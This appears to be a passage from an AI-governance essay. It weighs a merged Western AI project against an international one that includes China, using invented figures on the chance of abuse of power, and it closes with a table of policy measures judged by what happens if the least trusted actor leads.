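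The strategist has to estimate how the project would affect racing in the West and in China, how secure and fast it would be, and how whoever controls it would behave. Invented figures show why the controller's behaviour matters most. Suppose merging goes well in every other respect, raising the favoured actor's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering the chance of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.18. The favoured actor scored 0.8 in the illustrative example because it had a 0.1 chance of abusing its power. Now suppose that chance rises, at the expense of comfortable and open futures.

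| Illustrative values | Rival scores 0.5 | Rival scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.544 | 0.416 |
| Merge, chance of abuse stays at 0.1 | **0.582** | **0.484** |
| Merge, chance of abuse rises to 0.2 | 0.525 | **0.426** |
| Merge, chance of abuse rises to 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.369 |

Merging is better than doing nothing in the cases marked in bold. The two options are equally good when the chance of abuse reaches about 17 per cent if the rival scores 0.5, and about 22 per cent if it scores 0.1. So even under generous assumptions about everything else, a rise of seven to twelve percentage points would cancel the benefits of merging. Hadshar and Davidson give a good reason to expect some rise. When several companies have comparable systems, an official who wants to misuse one has to contend with the others, and an engineer who refuses an order can work elsewhere. In a single project, a few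 people might decide what the most powerful system does, or perhaps only the president, if the president controls it directly.

People who disagree about the character of the next administration might agree to a merger if its rules were settled first. The rules could require several governments or branches of government to approve any major use, give courts access to the project's records, and let outside companies use comparable systems. But governments would probably merge the projects in a hurry, after an accident or a Chinese breakthrough, when a leader could most easily refuse such conditions. Once the merger was complete, the companies that might have resisted would no longer be independent.

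An international project that includes China would have to be judged differently, because there would be no rival left to beat. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, it halved the chance of catastrophe to 0.10. It would then be better than doing nothing if its conditional value were above about 0.60 when the rival's is 0.5, or above 0.46 when the rival's is 0.1. The project could therefore be worth having even if it governed noticeably worse than the favoured actor, whose value is 0.8. A strategist who distrusts committees of governments could accept that. So could a Chinese strategist, who might swap the favoured actor and the rival and get a similar answer. Countries outside the contest might also prefer the project. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that they could lose their influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI as a race. Sinha observes that for India,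 which he puts in third place, every measure that slows China also slows everyone else.

It is hard to check that no member of a joint project is running a second one at home. Sinha compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is the 1970s missile agreements. Satellites could count missiles, but they cannot tell whether an AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. Members of a joint project could inspect one another inside it, but they would have to find undeclared sites some other way, probably by tracking chips. If chip controls drove China to make its own chips, they would also make that tracking harder.

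A single project fits badly with the Rideout strategy, which tries to make the AI industry hard to disrupt. Merging would put more of what matters in one organisation, so one act of sabotage, one theft or one bad appointment could do more damage. A government could reduce the danger from sabotage and theft by spreading the project over many sites and guarding it well, but neither measure would help against a bad appointment at the top.

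### What still helps if the wrong actor leads

A strategist can sort the measures in these three cases by asking whether she would still want each one if she learned that the contender she trusts least would end up leading.

| Measure | If the favoured actor leads | If the wrong actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Widen its margin | Widen the margin of any bad American leader; do less if China has built its own chips |
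| Security against theft | Protects its margin | Protects the wrong leader's margin too |
| Money for a careful company | Gives it more influence | Passes to whoever takes the company over |
| A single Western project | Ends racing within the West | Removes companies that could have resisted |
| Evaluators whom others appoint and pay | Check what it claims | Can warn others, until the leader expels them |
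| Repaired software and protected infrastructure | Limit damage from accidents and attacks | Still limit it |

Only the last measure works in much the same way under any leader, and its benefits are modest, since patched software would not stop a government with a decisive strategic advantage from doing what it liked to its own citizens. Security against theft is harder to judge than the table suggests. It entrenches a bad leader, but weak security could give several bad actors the same system at once. The strategist should still want strong security unless she thinks one unchallenged tyrant would be worse than a contest between several careless owners of the same AI. People who agree about everything else in this section could reasonably disagree about that.
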